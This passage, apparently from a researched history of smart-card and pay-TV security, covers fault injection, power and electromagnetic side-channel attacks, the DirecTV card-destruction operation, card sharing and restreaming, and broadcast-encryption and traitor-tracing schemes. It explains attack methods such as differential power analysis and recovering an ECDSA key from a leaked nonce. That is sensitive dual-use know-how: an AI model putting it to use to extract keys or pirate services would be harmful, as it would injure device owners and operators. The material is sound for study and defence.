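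*Optical Fault Induction Attacks* describes an attack using a second-hand camera flash, bought for $30 and mounted on a microscope, with aluminium foil to narrow the beam. The light could change any single bit in the chip's working memory, from 1 to 0 or from 0 to 1 depending on which part of the memory cell it hit.

The famous $30 figure excludes the cost of the probing station that held the microscope. The chip was an ordinary microcontroller that they had programmed to report its own memory, so the experiment did not read a key from a protected card. But they said that, as they understood it, the technique could carry out the RSA attack on at least one smart card then on sale.

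A metal shield or an encrypted bus makes the attack harder but doesn't prevent it. An attacker can shine an infrared laser through the back of the chip, where there is no shield, or target the processor's registers, which hold data after decryption. Colleagues of Skorobogatov and Anderson were developing circuits that represent each bit on two wires, with high then low for one value and low then high for the other. If both wires go high, that signals an alarm, so a single flash on one transistor should stop the chip instead of changing a bit unnoticed. Skorobogatov and Anderson acknowledged that these circuits were not simple to engineer.

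### What the power supply gives away

An attacker can eavesdrop on a card without causing a fault or opening the chip, by using a small resistor in the supply line to measure the current the card draws. Transistors use power when they switch, so this current depends slightly on the instructions and data the card is processing. In June 1998, Kocher (1998) announced that his company had tried three attacks of this kind on a large number of smart cards and had found all of the cards vulnerable.

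Kocher, Jaffe and Jun published the details the following year in *Differential Power Analysis*. The simplest attack is to look at a graph of the current the card draws. When a card encrypts with DES, the standard cipher of the time, the sixteen rounds of the calculation are plainly visible. Some public-key programs do one squaring for every bit of the private key, plus a multiplication when the bit is 1. If the two operations look different on the graph, the attacker can read the key from left to right. A programmer can prevent this by making the card follow the same sequence of instructions whatever the key, although that can slow the card down.

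Differential power analysis finds effects too small to see on any one graph. A DES key has 56 bits, and the last round uses 48 of them in eight groups of six. The attacker records the current during many encryptions, together with the encrypted results. He then guesses one group of six bits, for which there are 64 possibilities. For each recording, he calculates what a particular bit inside the card would have been if his guess were right. He puts the recordings where this bit is 1 in one pile and the recordings where it is 0 in another, and compares the averages at each moment j:

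**difference at j = average current at j when the bit is 1 − average current at j when the bit is 0**

If the guess is wrong, the calculated bit is right only about half the time, so the piles are effectively random and the difference approaches zero. If the guess is right, a spike appears at the moments when the card was handling that bit. The attacker can test each group separately, so he needs at most 8 × 64 = 512 guesses instead of 2⁴⁸ for all 48 bits at once. He can then try all 256 possibilities for the remaining eight bits of the key.

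With 1,000 recordings from a smart card, the correct guess produced clear spikes and two wrong guesses did not. In a more detailed measurement with 10,000 recordings, one bit changed the current by about 40 millionths of an ampere (µA), several times smaller than the ordinary variation at that point. Averaging many recordings makes such a small effect visible. If the ordinary variation were 200 µA, the typical error in the difference between two piles would be about 2 × 200/√m µA for m recordings. That is 40 µA with 100 recordings, as large as the effect, and 4 µA with 10,000.

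Equipment that could sample the current fast enough cost less than $400. A refined version of the method could extract DES keys from most smart cards using fewer than 15 recordings. Kocher and colleagues had extracted keys from almost 50 products, not all of them smart cards. The attacker needed to know little or nothing about how a product worked inside.

Makers can reduce the leakage or add noise, but a patient attacker can often overcome this by making more recordings. If the signal is halved, he needs four times as many, which he may be able to collect overnight. Heavy shielding can make the attack impractical, but it adds significantly to the device's price and size.

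Another defence is to make the timing unpredictable, so that the recordings no longer line up. Kömmerling and Kuhn recommended a randomised internal clock, which would carry out only about 200 to 300 steps for every 1,000 ticks from the reader. They considered the slowdown acceptable because most cards slowed down the incoming clock anyway. Kocher and colleagues warned that attackers have many ways to realign recordings, and that several vulnerable products had passed reviews because the reviewers used naive methods to process the data.

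Masking combines each secret value with a fresh random number before the card works on it. For example, the card can store a secret bit as two bits, one random and the other equal to the secret XOR the random one. Each bit alone is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the current the card draws while handling either one is unrelated to the secret. Masking requires more random numbers and more calculation, and an attacker can still combine measurements of the two bits, though he will usually need many more recordings.

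Kocher and colleagues preferred to design the whole system on the assumption that chips leak. A card could change its key after each transaction, or count how often it had used a key and stop before an attacker had enough recordings. But a simple counter would have worn out a pay-TV card. Some cards handled more than 1,000 exchanges an hour, and each memory cell survived at most about a million writes, so the counter could use up a cell in about six weeks of continuous viewing.

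### The IBM 4758 and its front door

A smart card has no battery, so it cannot detect tampering while it is switched off. Kömmerling and Kuhn pointed out that, before powering the card, an attacker could disable the circuit that erases its keys. They thought erasure was still highly effective in larger devices with their own battery, such as the IBM 4758.

The 4758 was a hardware security module, the same kind of device as the VISA module that kept PINs from a bank's programmers. IBM had been working on enclosures for such devices since the 1980s. For an earlier design, it wrapped the circuits in four layers of wire 80 µm thick and embedded them in hard epoxy filled with silica. Anyone drilling or dissolving a way in was likely to break a wire or cause a short circuit. Even so, cutting off the power may not erase the keys quickly enough, because memory chips can retain their contents for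 seconds afterwards, or for minutes or hours if the attacker cools them with liquid nitrogen.

In the best-known attack on the 4758, Mike Bond and Richard Clayton at Cambridge extracted keys in 2001 by giving the module a series of permitted commands, without tampering with its enclosure. IBM's banking software would make thousands of related DES keys on request and encrypt the same test value under each of them. Finding any one of 16,384 keys takes only about one 16,384th as much searching as finding a particular key. Bond and Clayton built a search machine from a circuit board that cost about $1,000, and it found a key in a day or two. They then used that key to make the module export more valuable keys in a form they could decrypt. The attack required the access of a bank employee with permission to load keys, and the module was supposed to restrain such insiders. IBM later corrected the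 software.

The enclosure still forced the attackers to use the command interface, where IBM could fix the mistake without replacing any hardware. Attackers had similarly used protocol flaws to discredit the Clipper chip, which the American government promoted for telephone encryption in the 1990s. However, Anderson and Kuhn heard from a reliable source that at least one chipmaker had reverse engineered the chip soon after its launch.

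### What a certificate covers

The 4758 had the highest rating, level 4, under FIPS 140, the US government's standard for cryptographic modules. The certificate covered the hardware and its basic start-up software, but not the banking commands that Bond and Clayton used.

FIPS 140 testing checks whether a module uses approved algorithms correctly and meets the requirements listed for its level. In the 1994 and 2001 versions, level 1 requires no special physical protection. Level 2 requires tamper evidence, such as a seal. At level 3, the module must also erase its keys if someone opens a cover or door. Level 4 requires an enclosure that detects penetration from any direction, and protection against abnormal voltages and temperatures.

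Under Common Criteria, the international scheme used for most smart-card chips, the maker states what the product should protect and against whom, often by following a standard profile for that type of product. An approved laboratory then checks the claims. The result includes an evaluation assurance level (EAL) from 1 to 7, which describes how thoroughly the laboratory examined the design, documents and tests. The EAL does not directly measure how hard the chip is to break.

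A separate part of the rating, AVA_VAN, covers the laboratory's search for weaknesses. BSI's *eUICC for Consumer and IoT Devices Protection Profile* (2025), which applies to the chips that store electronic SIMs, requires EAL4 with AVA_VAN.5, the most demanding level of this search. Such a chip may therefore have been tested against attackers as capable as those an EAL6 chip faced, although its design received less scrutiny. At AVA_VAN.5, the laboratory scores the attacks it finds using the points for identification and exploitation described in the first section. A chip can pass even if an attack is possible, as long as the attack is difficult enough.

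Laboratories use the attacks in this section to test chips. For its *OpenTitan Silicon Evaluation*, Fraunhofer AISEC etched and milled the packaging off a security chip with an openly published design, found the important circuits by the faint light that working transistors emit, and tested the chip against side-channel and fault attacks. But a laboratory can try only the attacks it thinks of, and only on the version of the product that the maker submits.

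### Breaks since 2010

In February 2010, the engineer Christopher Tarnovsky showed that the oldest method, probing a chip's internal wiring, still worked. His target was an Infineon chip used as a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), which stores a computer's encryption keys. According to CBS News' *PC Security Chip Hacked*, he spent six months learning to remove the packaging and mesh, tap the wiring with a needle and avoid traps in the chip's software. The instructions he recorded were unencrypted because he tapped them inside the chip. Redmond Magazine's *Black Hat Engineer Cracks TPM Chip* (2010) reports that he had obtained almost all of the chip's code.

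Infineon replied that it had known such an attack was possible, and called the risk manageable because "you are just attacking one computer". This is a reasonable answer for a TPM, where each chip protects one owner's data, but it would be less convincing for a chip that held a global secret. Tarnovsky said his technique would also work on chips of the same family in satellite television equipment and the Xbox 360. He thought it could let someone make game controllers without paying Microsoft for a licence.

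EUCLEAK, which Thomas Roche of the security company NinjaLab published in 2024, needed no probing needles. It used radio emissions from an Infineon chip in YubiKey 5 devices, small keys that people use to log in to their accounts. The chip signed messages with ECDSA, a common signature method. For each signature it chose a new secret number k and calculated

**s = (h + r·d) / k**

where d is the private key, h is computed from the message, and r and s form the signature. (All the arithmetic uses remainders, as in the earlier examples.) Anyone who learns k for just one signature can rearrange this to find the private key:

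**d = (s·k − h) / r**

The time the chip took to divide by k depended slightly on k, and this timing was visible in its emissions. Roche had to open the device's case and use about $11,000 of equipment. The measurements took only a few minutes, but the analysis took much longer. According to NinjaLab, the flaw had gone undetected for 14 years and through about 80 high-level Common Criteria evaluations.

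*Adventures in EM Side-channel Attacks* (Kondziela, 2025) describes how the security company NCC Group reproduced the attack at a client's request, so it did not depend on one researcher's skill. YubiKeys with firmware 5.7 or later do not have the flaw. Older ones remain vulnerable because Yubico does not allow firmware updates on devices it has already sold.

The next year, the Polish research group Security Explorations extracted a key from a certified chip using only software. The chip was an eSIM, which can download a mobile subscription instead of arriving with one, and it ran software from the company Kigen. *eSIM security* reports that the group obtained the private key for the certificate that identifies the card to mobile networks. Someone with this key can pose as the genuine chip. The group gave Kigen proof on 17 March 2025, and the company confirmed it three days later.

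Kigen's *Security Bulletin KGNSB-07-2025* (2025) links the problem to profiles for testing phones, some of which used publicly known keys and let people install small programs on the chip. The company says most eSIMs are not vulnerable, because many cannot be forced into test mode or do not have the known keys. Its software no longer lets anyone install programs through a test profile, and the industry restricted the profiles themselves. The researchers also relied on weaknesses in Java Card, the system that runs these programs. They had reported those weaknesses to Oracle in 2019. IoT Now's *Kigen GSMA eSA certified eSIMs bring security patching at scale* (2026) reports that a Kigen product on Infineon hardware held the mobile industry's security certificate by March 2026.

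Researchers now use lasers instead of a camera flash, and their results in 2026 varied with the chip's design. Ledger Donjon, the research team of the cryptocurrency wallet maker Ledger, tested TROPIC01, a security chip whose maker, Tropic Square, publishes its design. The team's *Laser Fault Injection on the TROPIC01 Open-Source Secure Element* reports that a laser pulse made the chip accept unauthorised firmware. The team could then run any program on the chip, but the hardware that stored the secrets still protected them. Tropic Square, which supplied the samples, says the team told it about the attack in late January 2026, less than two months after starting work.

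The same team also attacked Tangem, a cryptocurrency wallet in the form of a bank card. Its Samsung chip has an EAL6+ certificate and never releases the master key. Ledger Donjon's *Bypassing Tangem Card Security with a Laser Attack* (2026) puts the cost of the laboratory equipment at about $250,000, and the team also had to characterise the chip extensively. A thief who gets past the card's checks may not need to read the key, because he can have the card sign a payment.

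The Hacker News' *Laser Attack Resets Tangem Wallet* (2026) advises most owners not to worry, because an attacker must have the card and cut it open, which leaves obvious damage. Tangem cannot update cards it has already sold, so those cards will always have the flaw.

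## 1994–2010s: DirecTV, card replacement and card sharing

DirecTV began broadcasting to American homes by satellite in 1994. Its smart cards came from News Datacom (later NDS), the company behind VideoCrypt. Because the signal was digital, pirates could not recover the picture by lining up neighbouring lines, so they concentrated on the cards.

In its announcement of a new card (*DIRECTV To Begin Distribution Of New Generation Access Cards*, Widescreen Review, 2002), DirecTV described card changes as part of a long-standing business plan and called the idea "renewable security". The company issued four generations of cards in its first eight years, and pirates broke at least the first three.

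### Reprogrammed cards

Pirates found a back door in the first generation of cards, the F card, and dealers in Canada built a business on it. DirecTV had no licence to operate in Canada, and the authorities there did not treat piracy of American satellite services as a crime until 2002. According to Wired's *From the Eye of a Legal Storm, Murdoch's Satellite-TV Hacker Tells All* (2008), the dealers could pool about $50,000 to hire a programmer to reverse engineer the latest card, and pirate cards then sold for about $200 each. Ignoring the cost of the cards themselves, 250 sales would cover the $50,000, which is F in the first section's inequality.

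Those involved disagree about how much the trade earned. Christopher Tarnovsky, who later probed the Infineon chip described in the previous section, repaired pirate cards for Ron Ereiser, a Canadian dealer. Tarnovsky claimed dealers could make $400,000 in a weekend. Ereiser called talk of millions a month "an absolute crock", though he agreed the business was lucrative.

The second generation, the H card, came with receivers sold between late 1996 and early 1999. Two Bulgarian hackers working for Ereiser cracked it, despite its reputation as almost uncrackable. NDS had just hired Tarnovsky and let him keep working for Ereiser undercover. He gave Ereiser a program for making pirate cards. The program ran only with a small hardware key attached to the computer, and it made a limited number of cards, which NDS could disable whenever it liked.

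The £99 VideoCrypt clone was a new device, but pirate H cards were usually genuine cards with altered software, which limited their supply. H cards usually sold for over $400 on eBay, according to a hobbyist's account from 2001 reprinted in Coding Horror's *Revisiting the Black Sunday Hack*. The hobbyist also wrote that DirecTV could not simply look for the altered cards, because receivers reported to the company by telephone and pirates unplugged the line.

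### The operation of 21 January 2001

DirecTV could rewrite the software in its cards by satellite. It broadcast code that detected altered cards and damaged them, in some cases by trapping the card in an endless loop. Pirates repaired these looped cards with devices called unloopers, which used a form of fault injection: they lowered the card's voltage to break the loop.

Pirates also altered the cards so that DirecTV could no longer write to them. DirecTV got round this because it could reprogram the receivers as well. The Register's *DirecTV attacks hacked smart cards*, published in the days after the operation and based largely on sources among the pirates, gives the sequence:

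1. DirecTV sent a few bytes of data to every H card and reprogrammed the receivers to refuse any card that lacked them.
2. Pirates had to copy the bytes onto their cards by hand or make the cards writable again. The bytes appeared to do nothing, so this seemed harmless.
3. DirecTV repeated the process until it had made 63 updates, the last of them in November 2000.
4. By then, pirates had realised that the pieces formed a program. They predicted that it would let DirecTV disable their cards permanently, but the receivers now required it.
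5. On the evening of Sunday 21 January 2001, a week before the Super Bowl, DirecTV sent the command. It put an endless loop into a write-once part of the card's memory, where nobody could change it afterwards.

Accounts of the timing differ. The Register's sources said the first update came more than a year before the attack. Tarnovsky, who says he created the attack, told Wired that about five dozen pieces went out over two months. Both could be roughly right if most pieces went out near the end. The hobbyist's account is consistent with this, as it describes a change from monthly updates to weekly batches of four or five.

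Nobody published a reliable count of the cards destroyed. The Register reported "thousands", and Wired reported tens of thousands. The often-repeated claim that DirecTV destroyed 100,000 cards, removing 98% of the pirates' ability to watch, comes from the hobbyist's account, which attributes it only to "some". The story that DirecTV overwrote the first eight bytes of each card with "GAME OVER" comes from the same account. DirecTV would confirm only that it used countermeasures from time to time.

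The old unloopers no longer worked on most of the damaged cards, but pirates soon found another way to use them. Some already used emulators, in which an ordinary PC replaces the card, and these reportedly survived the attack. Next TV's *Black Sunday Fix Is in for DBS Pirates* describes a version for damaged cards. The PC sat between the receiver and the card, hid the damaged part of the card's memory and stopped satellite messages from reaching the card. The card presumably still did calculations that pirates could not reproduce in software.

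The webmaster of one pirate site expected this arrangement to work until DirecTV stopped broadcasting for H cards altogether. BSkyB had faced the same problem with its deactivation messages.

### The price of new cards

The third generation, the HU card, resisted pirates better than the H card, but hacked versions were on sale by January 2001. In April 2002, DirecTV began mailing the fourth generation. It had more than 10 million customers and planned to send more than 15 million cards in six months. A DirecTV executive quoted in Next TV's *Pirate-Hit DirecTV Swaps Cards Again* put the total cost at "several tens of millions of dollars", including postage, printing and customer service. That is a few dollars a card. Customers had three weeks to activate the new card, and a dedicated channel showed them how.

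DirecTV also took over the design of its cards from NDS, so it would no longer have to request a new card from a supplier and negotiate the fee.

DirecTV's competitor EchoStar, which ran Dish Network, spent over $94 million replacing all its cards after someone published code and instructions for hacking them in December 2000. According to testimony in a later trial, between 100,000 and 165,000 pirate cards followed, which means EchoStar spent roughly $570 to $940 for each one it shut out. This is far more than a card cost to make, because the company also had to replace every honest customer's card. The expense could still make sense if it turned enough pirates into subscribers or prevented many more pirate cards.

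### Did NDS help to break its rivals' cards?

EchoStar blamed NDS for the publication, and Canal+, the French pay-TV company, had already made a similar accusation. In late 1999, cheap counterfeit cards for Telepiù, the Canal+ service in Italy, became widespread. Telepiù's pre-tax loss grew from $187 million in 1999 to $255 million in 2000, according to *Satellite Espionage?* (Leonard, 2003), though piracy may not explain all of the increase.

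Canal+ sued NDS in California in March 2002, claiming that NDS had extracted the code from Canal+ cards in a laboratory in Haifa and arranged for a hackers' website to publish it. Next TV's *Canal Plus* reports that Canal+ put its damages at more than $1 billion and that NDS called the charges "outrageous and baseless".

The main witness for Canal+ was Oliver Kömmerling, Kuhn's co-author on the 1999 paper about attacking smart cards. He swore that he had set up the NDS laboratory in 1996 and taught its staff to extract the Canal+ code. His account of the leak was second-hand. He stated that NDS employees had told him the code went to California, where Tarnovsky arranged its publication. Tarnovsky's lawyer denied that her client was involved.

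No court decided who was right. News Corporation, which owned most of NDS, bought Telepiù with Telecom Italia, and the deal required the two sides to end their lawsuits. The buyers completed the purchase on 30 April, according to TV Technology's *Canal+ litigation against NDS terminated*. Canal+ then agreed to a dismissal that prevented it from bringing the same claims again. DirecTV had also sued NDS, in September 2002.

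EchoStar's case reached a jury in 2008. NDS did not contest that it had extracted and cracked the code in the cards used by Dish, but it denied publishing anything. NDS argued that descriptions of the cards' weaknesses had been online since 1998, according to Next TV's *Jury Mulls Value of Satellite Pirates' Booty*. The witnesses' work histories made it hard to know whom to believe. Tarnovsky had worked for NDS for a decade, at first under a false name and for some months on the payroll of the publisher HarperCollins. Ereiser, his former employer in the pirate trade, by then worked for EchoStar's security partner, NagraStar.

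The jury rejected EchoStar's theory. It found NDS liable only for one unauthorised interception of Dish's signal during a test of a piracy method, and set actual damages at $45.69. According to the Ninth Circuit's appeal ruling, *EchoStar Satellite Corporation v. NDS Group PLC* (2010), NDS had faced nearly $2 billion in damages and ended up liable for less than $2,000. The court ordered EchoStar to pay NDS $17.9 million in legal fees.

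The verdict did not establish who had published the code. It was undisputed that a competitor with a well-equipped laboratory could read the cards, and this is more useful for judging them. Such a competitor is a Class III attacker in IBM's classification, and it had a commercial reason to read the cards.

### How well the later cards held

The evidence that later cards resisted cloning is encouraging but comes mostly from interested parties. After the 2008 verdict, NDS claimed a "current record of zero piracy" in a statement quoted in Daswani's *NDS Escapes $1 Billion Piracy Claims*. Tarnovsky also thought NDS was far ahead of its competitor, but he had helped design its chips and hoped to work there again. Wired judged that satellite piracy had greatly diminished since its peak seven to ten years earlier. This is consistent with NDS's claim but doesn't prove it, because lawsuits and the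 change in Canadian law would also have reduced piracy.

Dish still had a serious piracy problem. Satellite Today's *EchoStar Dish Network Win Two Key Court Decisions in Ongoing Lawsuits* (2011) reports a judgment against Viewtech, which had sold more than a million receivers "designed, marketed and sold for piracy". The legal minimum was $200 per device, so the damages came to at least $200 million. The court counted receivers rather than cloned cards, and by then a pirate receiver did not necessarily need a cloned card.

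### Sharing one genuine card

In card sharing, a pirate pays for a subscription, uses one genuine card to obtain control words and sends them to many receivers. The card's own keys never leave the chip, so resistance to probing, glitches and power analysis does not prevent this.

VideoCrypt was vulnerable to this because all its cards gave the same answers. Kuhn lists a real-time version, by wire or radio, as an old proposal that nobody had implemented. It would have needed to carry only 60 bits every 2.5 seconds, or 24 bits per second.

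VideoCrypt viewers commonly used an offline version instead. Someone with a card recorded the control words for one programme, such as a Sunday episode of *Star Trek*, and published them on a web page. Viewers without a card taped the scrambled programme on an ordinary video recorder, downloaded the control words, and played the tape through a decoder while a PC supplied the control words in place of a card. The control words for an hour of television fill only about 11 kilobytes.

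Publishing the file was risky because the broadcaster might have hidden something in the card's answers that identified the card's owner. Kuhn recommended a "voter" program, which presumably compared files from several cards and kept what they had in common.

Digital television kept the basic weakness, since the smart card worked out the control word and then passed it to a separate chip in the receiver, which descrambled the picture. *Inhibiting Card Sharing Attacks*, a 2006 conference paper, attributes the spread of sharing to "open" satellite receivers, whose owners could install software that imitated a pay-TV system. With an Internet connection, such a receiver could get each control word from a distant server in time to use it. In 2012, The Conversation's *Pay-TV smartcard hacking* described people splitting the cost of one subscription among tens or hundreds of viewers.

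For the pirate, F is now little more than the price of a subscription and a server, and c is close to zero. However, the whole service depends on a card that the operator can switch off if it can identify it. The pirate can then buy another subscription, so the operator also needs the courts. A 2010 injunction from the Eastern District of California prohibited a group of sellers from trafficking in devices that used "Internet key sharing" against Dish. In 2016, another California court ordered a man accused of selling passcodes for a piracy server to pay the company $3.6 million (Knaub, 2016, *Dish Network Wins $3.6M Over Alleged Piracy Scheme*).

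### Tying control words to one receiver

An operator can make card sharing less convenient by changing the control word more often, because viewers lose some of the picture when a control word arrives late. This has limited value because control words are so short. Digital systems typically changed them every 5 to 10 seconds, and an Internet connection could easily carry even a 60-bit control word every second.

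Pairing is a stronger reply. The card encrypts the control word so that only the chip in one particular receiver can use it, and anyone who taps the connection gets a message that is useless elsewhere. But pirates may still learn a control word, for example by breaking one receiver's chip, and feed it to other people's genuine receivers. Roelse (2013), in *A New Key Establishment Protocol and its Application in Pay-TV Systems*, written at the pay-TV security company Irdeto, sets out a way to prevent this as well:

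1. Each receiver chip has its own private key. The operator makes a long-term key for that chip, encrypts it so that only that chip can read it, and signs the result.
2. Every few seconds, the operator broadcasts a random number r, protected by a key that all authorised cards share. The card (or software doing the same job) encrypts r with the chip's long-term key and passes it on.
3. The chip recovers r and calculates the control word itself:

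**control word = hash(r, operator's public key)**

A pirate who has learned r and wants another chip to accept it does not know that chip's long-term key. He can invent one, but he cannot sign it as the operator. If he signs it with his own key pair, the chip puts his public key into the hash and gets the wrong control word. He therefore has to break each receiver he wants to use, instead of using one break on the whole class.

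A pirate who breaks one authorised chip can still extract control words from it and send them to unofficial decoders. Roelse relies on two further obstacles to this. The descrambling algorithm is confidential and available only under licence, which makes unofficial decoders harder to build, and the operator can try to trace the source chip and revoke it.

The scheme also makes it cheaper to recover from a leak. In earlier protocols, every receiver depended on a secret held by a central organisation, and if it leaked, the operator had to replace every receiver. In Roelse's version, the organisation needs only the chips' public keys. If pirates stole every secret except the chips' private keys, the operator could replace those secrets without replacing customers' receivers. The European standards body ETSI included the protocol in a standard in July 2017.

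Other companies removed the connection between card and receiver. In 2014, the card maker NAGRA was working with EchoStar Technologies, a maker of set-top boxes, on a single secure device that would both work out the control word and descramble the picture. SatNews (2014) links this design directly to control word sharing. Many operators also gave up removable cards and put the security functions in the receiver's main chip. According to TV Technology's *Cardless security brings battleground inside the chip*, Kocher's company, Cryptography Research, was "cautiously optimistic" that this would be safer. But an operator without removable cards can no longer recover from a broken chip by posting a new card for a few dollars.

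### Restreaming the picture

None of these measures protects the picture after the receiver has decrypted it. A pirate can subscribe, record the output of a genuine receiver and send it over the Internet to customers, who no longer need a satellite dish or a special receiver. This typically takes several million bits per second for each viewer, compared with a few dozen bits per second for card sharing, but the difference mattered less as broadband became cheap.

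Court cases show that restreaming became a business. The streaming service SetTV opened in February 2017 and closed 16 months later, after Dish obtained a restraining order. MESA's *DISH, NAGRA Mark Win in SetTV Streaming Piracy Case* reports that SetTV was accused of rebroadcasting programmes from Dish's satellite signal. In April 2026, an American appeals court ruled in *Dish Network L.L.C. v. Fraifer*, a case about businesses that captured live Arabic-language channels and streamed them to customers in the United States. These cases do not show what share of piracy is now restreaming, or whether pirates chose it because the cards had improved or because it was easier to sell.

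The main technical countermeasure is to find the subscriber whose receiver supplies the stream. Škorić and Michiels (2020) explain in *The Blob* how an operator can do this with watermarks, small differences hidden in the picture. Sending every subscriber a different picture would use far too much bandwidth, so the operator sends everyone the same picture most of the time and occasionally broadcasts a short segment in two versions, each encrypted for a different group of subscribers. The version that appears in the pirate stream shows which group the source belongs to.

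The operator then divides that group and repeats the test. If each test halves the number of suspects, 24 tests are enough to find one receiver among 10 million. Pirates can lengthen the search by mixing the output of several receivers. The number of tests then grows with the square of the number of receivers they mix.

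## 1993–2010: different keys for every device, tracing and revocation

BSkyB could change VideoCrypt's secret only by sending every subscriber a new card. It would have been much cheaper to change the broadcast so that only the pirates' keys stopped working, but that would have required different cards to have different keys.

Cryptographers treat this as two problems. In broadcast encryption, a broadcaster sends one message that all devices can read except the ones it has revoked, even if the owners of the revoked devices pool their keys. In traitor tracing, the broadcaster tests a pirate device to find out whose keys are inside, so it can revoke them. The "traitor" is the customer whose device supplied the keys.

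The broadcaster encrypts the film or channel only once, with a temporary session key. The hard part is delivering that short key to the right devices.

### One message for everyone except the pirates

Amos Fiat, who had helped invent the identity check in VideoCrypt, worked on this problem with Naor. Their 1993 paper, *Broadcast Encryption*, describes two obvious solutions and explains why neither is practical. The broadcaster could give each device its own key and encrypt the session key separately for each one, but ten million subscribers would need ten million encryptions. Alternatively, it could create a key for every possible group of devices and give each device the keys of all its groups. One encryption would then be enough for any audience, but even with only 41 devices, each would have to store about a trillion keys.

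Fiat and Naor looked for something in between by assuming a limit on how many pirates work together. If pirates never cooperate, the broadcaster can create one key for each device and give it to every device except that one. To shut out device 3, it encrypts with key 3, which all the others have. To shut out several devices, it combines their keys, and each revoked device lacks one part of the combination. However, two revoked devices that cooperate can defeat this, because each has the key that the other lacks.

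To deal with larger gangs of pirates, the broadcaster divides the devices into groups at random, many times over. It splits the session key into pieces, one for each division, and a device needs all of them. The broadcaster sends each piece by using the simple method separately within every group of that division. With enough divisions, any ten pirates will all land in different groups at least once. In that division, no pirate has an accomplice in his group, so they cannot get that piece.

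For a billion devices and ten cooperating pirates, the simplest version divides the devices into 200 groups in 300 different ways, which requires 60,000 short messages. Fiat and Naor also had more efficient versions, but in all of them the broadcaster must choose the maximum number of cooperating pirates to protect against before handing out any keys.

### Kuhn's pool of keys

Kuhn proposed a key pool for pay-TV cards. The operator makes a table of 300 keys, with L = 10 rows of K = 30 keys each, and gives every card one key from each row. About one card in 30 contains any particular key, but there are about 590 trillion possible combinations of ten keys.

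If pirates open some cards, the operator retires every key those cards contained. It then sends the session key encrypted separately under each remaining key, and an honest card needs only one of those keys to decrypt it. The operator has to replace an honest card only if the pirates have found all ten of its keys in other cards.

The chance that one opened card does not contain a given key is 1 − 1/K. The chance that C opened cards all miss it is (1 − 1/K)^C, so the pirates have the key with probability 1 − (1 − 1/K)^C. An honest card becomes useless if this happens in all L rows:

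**share of honest cards to replace = (1 − (1 − 1/K)^C)^L**

| Cards opened, C | Share of keys compromised | Honest cards to replace | Out of 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 29% | 0.0004% | about 40 |
| 20 | 49% | 0.08% | about 8,400 |
| 50 | 82% | 13% | 1.3 million |
| 100 | 97% | 71% | 7.1 million |

An attacker who opens 20 cards compromises about half of the keys, and an honest card then has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing all ten of its keys. If the attacker opens 100 cards, each key has a 97% chance of being compromised, and most honest cards lose all ten.

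Microprobing is expensive for each card, so opening 100 cards instead of 20 costs the pirates roughly five times as much, but the operator then has to replace about 850 times as many cards. The operator could delay this increase by using 300 keys in each row. Opening 100 cards would then spoil only about 34 honest cards in 10 million, but each new session key might need 3,000 encryptions instead of 300.

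CPRM, a commercial copy-protection system from IBM, Intel, Panasonic and Toshiba, used a very similar scheme that also gave each device one key from each column of a table. Naor, Naor and Lotspiech report in *Revocation and Tracing Schemes for Stateless Receivers* that DVD Audio discs set aside 3 megabytes for the encrypted session keys, enough to revoke about 10,000 devices.

### Revocation trees

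In 2001, Naor and colleagues published two methods that never shut out an honest device and need no limit on the number of pirates. They treat the devices as the ends of a branching tree. Every point in the tree has a key, and a device stores the keys on the path from its own position to the top. In this tree of eight devices, the broadcaster has revoked device 3:

```
              A
      ┌───────┴───────┐
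      B               C*
  ┌───┴───┐       ┌───┴───┐
  D*      E       F       G
┌─┴─┐   ┌─┴─┐   ┌─┴─┐   ┌─┴─┐
1   2   3   4*  5   6   7   8
        ×

* key used for the broadcast    × revoked device
```

Device 3 stores its own key and the keys E, B and A, so the broadcaster avoids all four. It encrypts the session key three times, with key C for devices 5 to 8, key D for devices 1 and 2, and device 4's own key. Every other device has exactly one of these keys. If the broadcaster revokes more devices, it again uses only keys that none of them has, so the revoked devices gain nothing by pooling their keys.

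The players do not have to store earlier revocations, because the current message contains everything they need. This suits disc players, which may go years without connecting to the manufacturer.

The second method, called subset difference, needs fewer encryptions. It has a key for "every device under A except device 3", so one encryption is enough in this example. But each device belongs to too many such groups to store all their keys, so it calculates them as needed.

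The broadcaster starts with a random secret label at A. A one-way calculation turns that label into labels for B and C, then into labels for the points below them, and so on. Anyone with a label can calculate the labels below it but not those above. The label at device 3 produces the key for "everyone except 3".

Device 5 receives the labels of B, G and 6, the branches just off its own path. From B's label it can calculate E's and then device 3's, so it can work out the key. Device 3 receives the labels of C, D and 4, and it cannot calculate its own label from any of these. The broadcaster repeats the arrangement for the smaller trees inside the large one, so each device stores seven secrets in all.

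The table below shows the requirements for N devices, of which r are revoked. The last two columns are for about a billion devices (2³⁰), with 1,000 revoked.

| Method | Secrets stored per device | Encryptions sent | Stored, a billion devices | Sent, a billion devices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate key for each device | 1 | N − r | 1 | about a billion |
| First tree method | log₂N + 1 | at most r·log₂(N/r) | 31 | at most 20,000 |
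| Subset difference | ½(log₂N)² + ½log₂N + 1 | at most 2r − 1 | 466 | at most 1,999 |

With the same 3 megabytes on a DVD Audio disc, the subset difference method could revoke about 250,000 devices instead of 10,000, partly because it can revoke a whole branch at once, such as all the devices from one manufacturer.

### Finding the traitor

A broadcaster can revoke a key only if it knows which one leaked. *Tracing Traitors* (Chor, Fiat and Naor, 1994) introduced schemes for finding the source of a leak. Each customer gets a different set of keys, so the keys in a pirate device identify at least one of the customers who supplied them.

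The tree methods allow tracing without taking the pirate decoder apart. Suppose a decoder contains the keys of devices 3 and 6. The tester encrypts the session key separately for the groups under B and C, then replaces the copy for B with random data. The decoder still works, because it can use device 6's keys. When the tester replaces C's copy as well, the decoder stops working, so it must contain the keys of a device under C. The tester divides C into F and G and continues until only device 6 is left, then revokes it and searches for device 3 in the same way.

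A decoder may work only some of the time, so the tester has to compare how often it succeeds. The method also assumes that the tester can reset the decoder to its original state, because a decoder that isn't reset might detect the tests and stop responding. Even if the search does not identify a customer, it finds a way to encrypt broadcasts that honest devices can read but the pirate decoder cannot, which is good enough for the broadcaster.

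### DVDs could not revoke a player

The Content Scrambling System (CSS), which protected ordinary DVDs, used none of these methods. In 1999, hackers released DeCSS, a program that decrypted the discs. *Renewable Traitor Tracing* (Jin and Lotspiech, 2007) describes CSS as a shared-key scheme that could not revoke users.

The design of CSS, the DVD encryption system, turned a single leak into a class break. This is true even if one careless maker of player software was at fault, as people often say. DeCSS was software, so anyone could copy it for free, and the industry could not block it without also blocking honest customers.

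### AACS could revoke, but too slowly

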